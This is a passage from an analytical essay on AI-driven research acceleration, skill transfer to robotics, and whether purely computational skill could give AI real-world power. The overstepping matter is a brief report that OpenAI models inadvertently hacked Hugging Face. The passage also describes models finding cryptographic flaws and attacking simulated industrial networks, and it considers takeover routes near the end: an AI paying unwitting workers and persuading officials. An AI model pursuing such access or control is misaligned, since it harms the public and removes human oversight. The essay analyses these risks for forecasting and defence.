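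AI copies also have to coordinate so that they learn from each other's results instead of duplicating them. Like Lambert, Trammell worries that copies of one model are too similar, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI copies can share code and experimental records immediately, without years of education. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-off improvement in coordination.

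Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as systems for managing teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI itself, the explosion happens later. If it improves more slowly than AI, research may become permanently faster without continuing to accelerate.

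There is very little evidence about which of these will happen. Trammell proposes a test in which larger and larger groups of agents work for a fixed time on the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. The point at which extra agents stopped helping would show how many could usefully work at once. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can rise.

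### Clinical trials and colliders

Even a three-month training run is short compared with many physical experiments. A clinical trial that measures whether a cancer drug improves five-year survival has to follow patients for five years, long enough for 20 such runs one after another. The Large Hadron Collider produced its first collisions in 2009, 15 years after CERN approved it, which is long enough for 60 runs.

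A clinical trial can be as short as a training run when the outcome it measures happens quickly. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech needed less than four months from the first injections in their large COVID-19 vaccine trial to show that the vaccine worked. Infections were so common that the researchers soon had enough cases to compare.

The more important difference is that an AI company can often shorten a training run and still learn whether its idea works. A medical trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years. Doctors can sometimes measure an earlier sign instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but researchers first have to follow patients for years to find out whether that sign predicts survival.

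AI research would face delays more like a particle collider's if it needed many more chips than the world already had. Companies would have to build new factories and power plants, which takes years, and AI could shorten that time only by improving physical construction.

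## Whether skill gained in computational domains carries over to the physical world

If AI research accelerates, a company could soon have systems that are far better than people at mathematics, programming and building AI, but that have practised only inside computers. Whether they would also be good at running a factory or planning a clinical trial depends on transfer, which is the degree to which training on some tasks improves performance on tasks the system did not train on. With strong transfer, a company could develop broadly superhuman AI in its data centres before the rest of the world had much experience of it. If transfer is weak, AI would need separate experience for each new skill, and much of that experience could be gained only as fast as physical processes allow.

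### Reed's argument that skill needs practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that transfer will be weak. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doesn't expect this to lead quickly to AI that surpasses people at everything. Kelly argued that thinking can't replace experiments, and Reed adds that it can't replace practice either.

Reed's first premise is that nobody becomes good at most things without practising them. He thinks the unevenness of current AI supports this, since a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law. He also points out that much recent progress in adding new skills comes from training environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds them, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure.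 Reed argues that if training on one skill improved many others, AI companies should have been able to demonstrate it by now.

The next premise is that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks. The internet is full of descriptions of work and advice about it, but has few step-by-step records of people doing it. Programming is an exception because code is itself text, so a public archive of code records the task itself. Reed compares current training for most other work to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games.

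Reed argues that better sample efficiency, meaning that a system learns more from each example, can't make up for the lack of data on most important tasks, because the relevant data don't exist at all. Even a system that learned a thousand times as much from each example would learn nothing if there were none. He suggests imagining how slowly AI would have learned to program if the internet had never existed.

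His last premise is that simulation can't fill the gap. One reason is that automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated test measured the real skill, just as maintainers would reject many code changes that pass the tests. The deeper reason comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they buy, sell and vote for, so some information doesn't exist until they make those choices. A company can't use a simulator, however good, to find out how customers will respond to a product they have never been offered.

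Reed concludes that the missing data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy. Without that data, automated research would raise scores on the company's own tests while the AI improved much less at the tasks those tests are meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

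Some of what AI companies do fits this picture. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a company that makes contracting software. The two companies turn contracting workflows into tasks for training and evaluating AI agents. OpenAI evidently thinks its models need practice at this work and that it needs outside help to provide that practice. But the example shows that a company can collect such data from a few partners without first deploying its AI across the whole economy.

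The claim that most tasks have no relevant data is also weaker than it looks, because which data are relevant depends on transfer. If debugging programs teaches a model to find the causes of faults in general, then records of debugging are relevant to repairing an engine. Reed's third premise therefore can't establish that transfer is weak, because the premise itself depends on transfer being weak.

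### The ability to learn as the thing that carries over

People who expect a faster path can argue that automated research would produce systems that learn new tasks from little experience. This argument doesn't require an AI to know how to run a company before it is deployed. It could learn on the job, as new employees do, who have usually never done the job before but can often do it well after a few months.

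In her conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Cotra suggests that ten million attempts at various video games might reduce the real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. Her numbers are only illustrative, but greater sample efficiency would matter even if the AI gained it without seeing a legal case. Suppose 100 law firms, each handling 1,000 cases a year, let an AI learn from their work. Collecting ten million cases would take 100 years, while collecting 10,000 would take about five weeks. If a case takes a year to reach a verdict, the AI also has to wait a year to learn the result.

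Cotra also thinks AI may lack only one or two key abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own errors or learning without huge amounts of data. If these reached human level, it might become reliable at many tasks without separate training on each.

Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such a learner. To choose between two learning algorithms, they would need a diverse set of real problems to test them on. He notes that evolution had one. Researchers could respond by keeping whole families of games and programming tasks out of the training data and checking which algorithm learns them fastest. This would measure how well a system learns unfamiliar computational tasks, but a system that did well might still learn poorly from customers or machines.

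Human learning extends far beyond the problems that shaped it. People can learn to fly a plane in less than a hundred hours, for example, though flying played no part in human evolution. But the problems that shaped human learning involved bodies, objects and other people, and a set of programming tasks includes none of these. Evolution is therefore weaker evidence that skill gained from programming would carry over to the physical world.

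### What would decide between the two views

In an April 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan largely agreed on what evidence would settle their disagreement. Narayanan expects much of AI's learning to require deployment. He says significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count strongly against this view. The experiment he would find most persuasive is developing a real-world capability entirely or mostly in a lab. His examples are driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

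He would be convinced even if the resulting agent were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. However, he separates tasks by how serious mistakes are and by how easy it is to collect data. A reader can correct an error in an AI's research report, but an AI that shops online may spend money on the wrong thing.

The main difficulty in testing transfer, as Cotra points out, is that outsiders have to know what a model was trained on. AI companies don't disclose this for their leading models. If such a model does well at a task that looks unfamiliar, it may have transferred a skill from elsewhere, or its developer may have trained it on that task. Experiments on small open models avoid much of this uncertainty because the experimenters choose the final training data, but small models may not transfer skills as well as large ones.

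### Training in one domain and testing in others

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They then compared the model's scores, in percent, before and after this training.

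| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 |

The training method made a large difference. Huan and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions to the same problems. It reached 85.0% on the mathematics test, close to the first copy's score, but its programming score fell to 21.9% and its instruction-following score to 42.3%.

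The gains in the table probably overstate transfer. The starting model had been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions, so some of its low scores, especially the 10.7% on planning, may reflect answers in the wrong form. Any training that taught it to finish its reasoning and state an answer could raise its score.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that could already reason step by step and trained separate copies on mathematics, programming and knowledge-based subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The copy trained on mathematics improved by 3.1 percentage points on mathematics tests but fell by 1.8 points on everything else combined. The copy trained on programming also became worse outside its own domain.

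Hu and colleagues also compared 18 public models with the same models before reinforcement learning. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both improved by an average of 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, but scored 0.3 points lower on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Larger models didn't transfer their skills any better, although the largest had only 32 billion parameters.

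The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, practice at mathematics tends to improve programming but does little for performance on medical questions. Many medical questions depend on facts, such as a drug's side effects, that mathematical practice doesn't teach. A test of facts may therefore miss an improvement in reasoning. It may also miss an improvement in the ability to learn, because it gives the model nothing new to learn.

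A cleaner test of reasoning is to train a model on problems that look quite different from those it is tested on. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics problems. They then tested it on very hard mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The model solved 16% before the puzzle training, 23% after imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions, and 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles. It solved 36% when the reward also included a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

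Before training, the model almost never made a tentative guess to test or backtracked from a failed approach. After imitating the puzzle solutions, it made about two such guesses per attempt at a mathematics problem and checked its work 4 times, up from 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut the guessing by 70% and the backtracking by 80%. The bonus largely prevented these declines.

The model already knew a lot of mathematics from its original training, so training on the puzzles improved how it used that knowledge. This is the kind of transfer Cotra's argument depends on, since noticing a mistake and trying something else is useful almost everywhere. But some of the early improvement may have come from the stronger model, which had practised mathematics and could have passed on its habits through the puzzle solutions. Mathematics and logic puzzles are also alike in having exact rules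 and definite answers.

Other experiments give mixed results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved models' puzzle-solving but often made them worse at programming. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on mathematics before science scored 2.5 points higher on science than one trained on science alone, but training on other domains did little to improve performance on logic and puzzles. In *Gym-V* (2026), which covers tasks that involve images, training on a broad range of tasks transferred better than training on a narrow range, and training on a single game mostly failed to help with other games. Cotra's scenario involves training on as many domains as possible, so the single-game result is only weak evidence against it.

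### A language model in control of a robot

Robots are a harder test because text contains few records of how to move a gripper. Developers usually teach robots by demonstration. One expert told Scientific American that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that in 2023 Google used 130,000 demonstrations to turn a language model into a robot controller. Reed expects most skills to require this kind of slow, expensive data collection.

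OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as a model for computer use, software engineering, mathematics, science and professional work, and reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules the player has to discover. Within days, people found that Astra could also control robots.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) measured this ability on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks. At each step, Astra received images from three cameras and the positions of two robot arms. It output target positions for the grippers, and conventional software calculated the joint movements. The researchers did not train Astra for the test. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, a higher average than any of the 40 specialist robot models on the public leaderboard. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of those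 models.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra did best where the robot had to work out what to do, and worst where it had to move accurately. For example, one task involved solving an equation, and Astra completed it in 40% of attempts, while no specialist model had ever completed it. But Astra built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialist. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra received a written description of each task and how it was scored, and the specialists didn't.

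With the same set-up, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of attempts, so Astra's success must come from its training rather than from the software that moved the joints. Practice at using computers or designing objects in three dimensions may have carried over to robots. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on robot data, which is plausible because it had a robotics team at the time. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI moved that team into its research on general models. Outsiders don't know what Astra trained on, so they can't tell how much of its skill carried over from computational domains.

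Astra can do much better with more help. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo when it first studied the benchmark's demonstrations, wrote itself notes and code, and then had up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate, because it could often detect that an action had failed and try again. Cotra thinks this ability to detect and recover from failures is one of the main ones AI lacks. However, Astra still had trouble telling which part of a task remained unfinished, and its notes helped much less on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations.

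Extra attempts are also less useful outside a simulation, because a real robot may break something or an object may end up where the robot can't reach it. Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe actions damaged equipment in their hardware tests. This supports Narayanan's point that the consequences of errors matter separately from the supply of data.

Tests on real robots show the same divide between easy and precise movements. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. But progress has been fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests by the robotics company XDOF in which Astra averaged a 19.6% success rate on 16 two-armed tasks and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2% two months later. The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt,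 which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Speed is a more serious problem. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of robot walking required 250 calls to the model, at about 40 seconds each. The simulation paused during each call, so the walk took nearly three hours to complete. Narayanan is willing to overlook slowness when judging whether AI has a capability, but in the physical world slowness can make a task impossible, such as catching a falling cup.

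Developers can have a language model supervise a faster controller. Before Astra's release, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. This combination works partly because the controller has learned from physical demonstrations, so the approach still needs such data, but less of it.

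### Ten tasks and five practice attempts

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test that comes closer to measuring how well AI learns from little experience. The test consists of ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A model gets five practice attempts at each task and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a scene with a new room, lighting and layout.

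GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

Five practice attempts are far fewer than the hundreds of demonstrations that specialist robots usually need for a task. If a general model can learn a physical task this quickly, Reed's third premise is much weaker, because a company could collect the missing experience in an afternoon. The successes don't prove that a model can learn this quickly, since the models may have relied more on their original training than on the practice. The failures show that their original training plus five attempts was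 not enough for soft or awkward objects.

These failures may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the odds that the best available system outperforms an older robot model. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, found that these odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the preceding year. On precision tasks, where it had measured no progress during that year, they rose 21-fold. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking.

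### Seeing, and being right every time

Robots also need perception, which a model can't learn from a proof checker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to test whether a model that answers one can also answer the others.

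The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

The last finding is the most relevant to transfer. Training on mathematics and programming has made models much better at reasoning at length, but more reasoning can't recover a detail the model misread in the picture. The 73% is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how many questions include images. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

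Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of a subtler weakness. GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models were shown a shelf of law journals with visible gaps, and on all three attempts they answered that two more books would not fit. They also described the chains pulling a plough as slack when they were taut. A robot would need to judge both things correctly before it touched anything. Elorian chose these examples because the models failed, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

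Small error rates matter more in physical work because errors accumulate. If a chore requires 20 correct judgements in a row and a robot makes each with 98% accuracy, it will get all 20 right only about 67% of the time. A robot that detects its mistakes can do better if those mistakes are reversible.

### What robots cannot show about markets and voters

The results on robots weaken Reed's claim that AI becomes good only at what it has practised, but not his argument about markets. A simulator can represent a humanoid and a dishwasher because physicists already know the relevant laws of motion, and the simulation doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Companies have no comparable theory for calculating who will win an election or what people will pay for a new product.

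Some of these skills also depend on competitors. Narayanan doubts that running a successful company is a fixed ability, because success means having an advantage over others, and a rival could use a copy of the same AI. Cotra accepts this but still expects companies that don't follow AI's advice to fall behind. On either view, a test inside a data centre could not establish that an AI was superhuman at business, because that would depend on what its competitors were using.

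Reed allows some exceptions to his argument. An AI company can be its own customer for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work, so its models can practise those on real problems inside the company. He also thinks superintelligence is possible and will change the world greatly within 50 years. His argument therefore supports version (b) of the ceiling objection, which is about speed, and not version (a).

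Even strong transfer would only reduce the number of real-world trials an AI needs, and some trials are far slower than others. An AI learning to win American presidential elections would get one trial every four years, whereas one learning to fold laundry could practise on a thousand robots at once and see the results within minutes.

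## What an AI could do with computational skill alone

The reply to the ceiling objection doesn't depend entirely on transfer. Suppose an AI far outperformed people at mathematics, programming and AI research, but was no better than today's models at biology, business or handling objects. It could still have large effects if people depend heavily on things made of code and mathematics.

### A theorem and a nanomachine

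Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, doubted in 2021 that skill at mathematics would matter in this way. He and Ngo were debating how hard it would be to make AI safe. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still much less general than people had assumed such work required. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with an AI designing nanomachinery that factories made of proteins could build. He called these different orders of problem, and thought it no coincidence that only the second had "a path to pivotal impact", meaning a way to change the world decisively.

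The first half of this contrast has held up well. A mathematician and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and the proof gave nobody any power. It doesn't help break codes either, contrary to what people sometimes suppose, because an attacker could always use a method that relied on the hypothesis without waiting for a proof.

The second half contains two claims. The first is that designing nanomachinery is much harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody has yet reported an AI that can design it. The second is that the harder problem is the one that leads to power. The second claim may be true of these two problems, but the Riemann hypothesis is a poor guide to what mathematics and programming can do in general, because very little equipment depends on a proof of it.

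Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that skill stays narrow. According to Ngo, he argued that the difference between proving theorems very well and influencing the world is much smaller than people expect. On that view, a superhuman AI mathematician would be dangerous mainly because of its abilities outside mathematics.

### The mathematics that protects data

Cryptography is a part of mathematics that a great deal of equipment depends on. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a digital signature lets a computer check who sent a payment order or a software update. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) as writing that critical infrastructure, the most sensitive government networks and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" rely on cryptography.

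Many of these methods rely on a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Cryptographers trust these problems because people have tried to solve them for decades and failed, but nobody has proved that they are hard. A better mathematician might therefore find a weakness by thought and computation alone. Anyone could easily verify a complete break by checking whether it recovers a test key.

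On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic algorithms that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the algorithms themselves, so organisations will have to switch to different algorithms, not just fix a faulty program. The companies told the US government before the public. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

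They also say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

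A weakness in a cipher can be too small to exploit in practice. An attacker who had to search 2¹²⁸ keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and could try 10¹⁸ a second would need about 11 trillion years. A discovery that made the search a million times as fast would still leave 11 million years, but one that made it 10²⁴ times as fast would leave less than a thousandth of a second. Outsiders don't know how large the new discoveries are, or how much of the work the models did.

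Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports on later research into lattices, the mathematical structures behind some quantum-resistant methods. Anthropic wrote that this work had no practical consequences for today's security but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

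Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who pointed out in July that the world was already switching to new cryptographic methods, so AI could help test them before everyone relied on them. Green made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all of the hard problems that cryptographers have found, because there would then be nothing to switch to.

### Finding flaws in software and using them

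Most attackers can use mistakes in ordinary programs, so they don't need new mathematics. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between discovering a flaw and developing an exploit, a way to use the flaw to do something the program should not allow. A computer can check whether an exploit works by running it on a test machine, so hacking is largely computational.

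Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April so they could secure their software. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

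The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, which suggests that earlier models were also good at finding flaws.

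Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that how society should respond to a model depends more on how capable it is than on whether it was a sudden leap. The same point applies to the ceiling objection. If several models can do the work of elite security researchers, skill confined to computers already has consequences outside them.

Some of the computers at risk control physical equipment. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a simulated network called Cooling Tower to test whether models can break into the systems that run industrial machinery, according to DIGIT. In an early test, Mythos Preview got stuck before it reached the specialised equipment. Epoch AI reports that the version released in April completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed each time. Failed attempts carry no penalty in the simulation, but on a real network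 they may alert the defenders.

Newer models appear even more capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that at first only trusted testers would have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

### Whether institutions can act in time

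Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside summary of their original essay, lists the steps between development and these effects. Somebody has to invent a method, turn it into a product and persuade people to adopt it, and organisations and laws then have to change to make good use of it. Companies, regulators and courts can intervene at each step.

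They apply this even to AI that improves itself. Many limits on what an AI can do come from the permissions people give it and the institutions it has to work through, and a better technical design doesn't remove them. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have far more power.

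*AI as Normal Technology* recommends countering misuse by protecting the targets. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes its example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. Email filters and browser warnings can stop these attacks, whereas an AI that refused to write anything an attacker could use would also refuse many legitimate requests.

The response to the cryptographic discoveries partly supports them. The discoverers told the government, and on 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

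However, institutions can be slow to adopt defences, just as they can be slow to adopt AI. Britain's timetable still gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, and an American executive order from June gives government agencies until 2035 to finish. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a future upgrade can't protect copies they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system for its own use, and criminals can use AI against it in the meantime.

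The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, objects more generally that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious ones. For example, few hospitals use advanced AI to predict sepsis, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such figures by measuring how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

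That average is weak evidence about criminals, who can do harm even if they are few. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that in May Google detected a major cybercrime group that had used AI to find an unknown software flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale. The security practitioners in the article consider the alarm about Mythos exaggerated, partly because similar capabilities had been available for some time. Google's detection of the plan also supports the view that institutions can respond.

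AI companies also use their models before any customer does. The AI Futures Project points out that these companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and have strong reasons to try their newest models on their own research. Accidents can also happen without a malicious user. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner.

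Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that any use of a model counts as deployment, including use by its developer. This would keep their thesis true but make it less reassuring, because the developer might then be the only institution able to act.

Speed also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On that scale, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations, including hospitals and water treatment plants, had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)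 quotes the signatories' view that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years.

### From access to lasting control

An attacker can do great damage through computers without gaining lasting control of anything. Operators can disconnect a compromised machine, restore a backup or run some equipment by hand. An AI that shut down the electricity grid might also cut the power to its own data centre.

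It would also need new chips as the old ones failed. The most advanced chips are printed with machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and one such machine has more than 100,000 parts. In the comments on Ngo's document, the researcher Carl Shulman guesses that if the world lost ASML, rebuilding its capacity would take more than two years but no more than ten. An AI with only computational skill might improve the machines' designs and control software, but it would still depend on people to make the parts.

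However, people might cooperate. An AI that earned money by writing software could pay for physical work, and the workers wouldn't have to know who was employing them. This makes Pinker's picture of a powerless brain in a vat less reassuring.

Persuasion could also bring an AI power, although it isn't a computational domain. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, given how much more persuasive some people are than others. It also expects superintelligent AI to influence officials into removing bureaucratic obstacles. Persuasion at that level would take more than skill at mathematics and programming, so it depends on those skills transferring to persuasion or on practice with people.

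### How many experiments are necessary

Some goals, such as a new drug or Yudkowsky's nanomachine, require knowledge of the physical world. Computational skill can still help, because designing an experiment, analysing its results and working out what a theory predicts are partly mathematical.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 possible explanations for a disease, all equally likely, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes or a no. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. Choosing each experiment so that half of the remaining explanations predict a yes and half a no would leave a single explanation after ten experiments.

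| Method | Experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test one explanation at a time | About 500 | About 42 years |
| Rule out half each time | 10 | 10 months |
| Use old data to rule out 90%, then half each time | 7 | 7 months |
| Run ten well-chosen experiments at once | 10 | 1 month |

The last row is possible if the researcher numbers the explanations in binary and each experiment reveals one digit of the correct explanation's number. No intelligence could always find the answer with nine yes-or-no experiments, because nine results have only 512 possible combinations. If noise gives each result a 10% chance of being wrong, the minimum rises to about 19 experiments.

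The savings in the table are the best case, because real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly and the right explanation may not be on the list. But the example shows that better thinking can save a lot of time without making any single experiment faster, though some experiments are still necessary.

In some cases the existing data may be enough. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Einstein completed this theory of gravity in 1915. By 1911 he had realised that the effects of gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

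Physicists could even check the theory against an old measurement. Nineteenth-century astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. In general relativity, the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is:

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the orbit's longest diameter, and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds a century. Gunnar Nordström's rival theory of 1913 gives about 7 arcseconds a century in the opposite direction, so an AI with both theories could have chosen between them without a new observation.

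Other predictions could not be tested immediately. The theory implies that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the edge of the Sun, and at the time astronomers could measure this only during a total eclipse. Rain spoiled an attempt in 1912, the outbreak of war disrupted another in 1914, and astronomers did not succeed until 1919.

If an AI passed Hassabis's test, it would show that a great discovery can be made from data that people already have. A failure would be harder to interpret, because there may be too little text from before 1912 to train a capable model. Asking the question also hints that it can be answered, since the experimenters know that the evidence of the time was sufficient. In most research, nobody knows this in advance.

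General relativity is also an unusually favourable case, because a few principles and a little data determine so much of it. Reasoning alone could not have revealed the mass of the muon in 1911. Physicists discovered the particle in cosmic rays in 1936, and they still have to measure its mass because even today's theories don't predict it.

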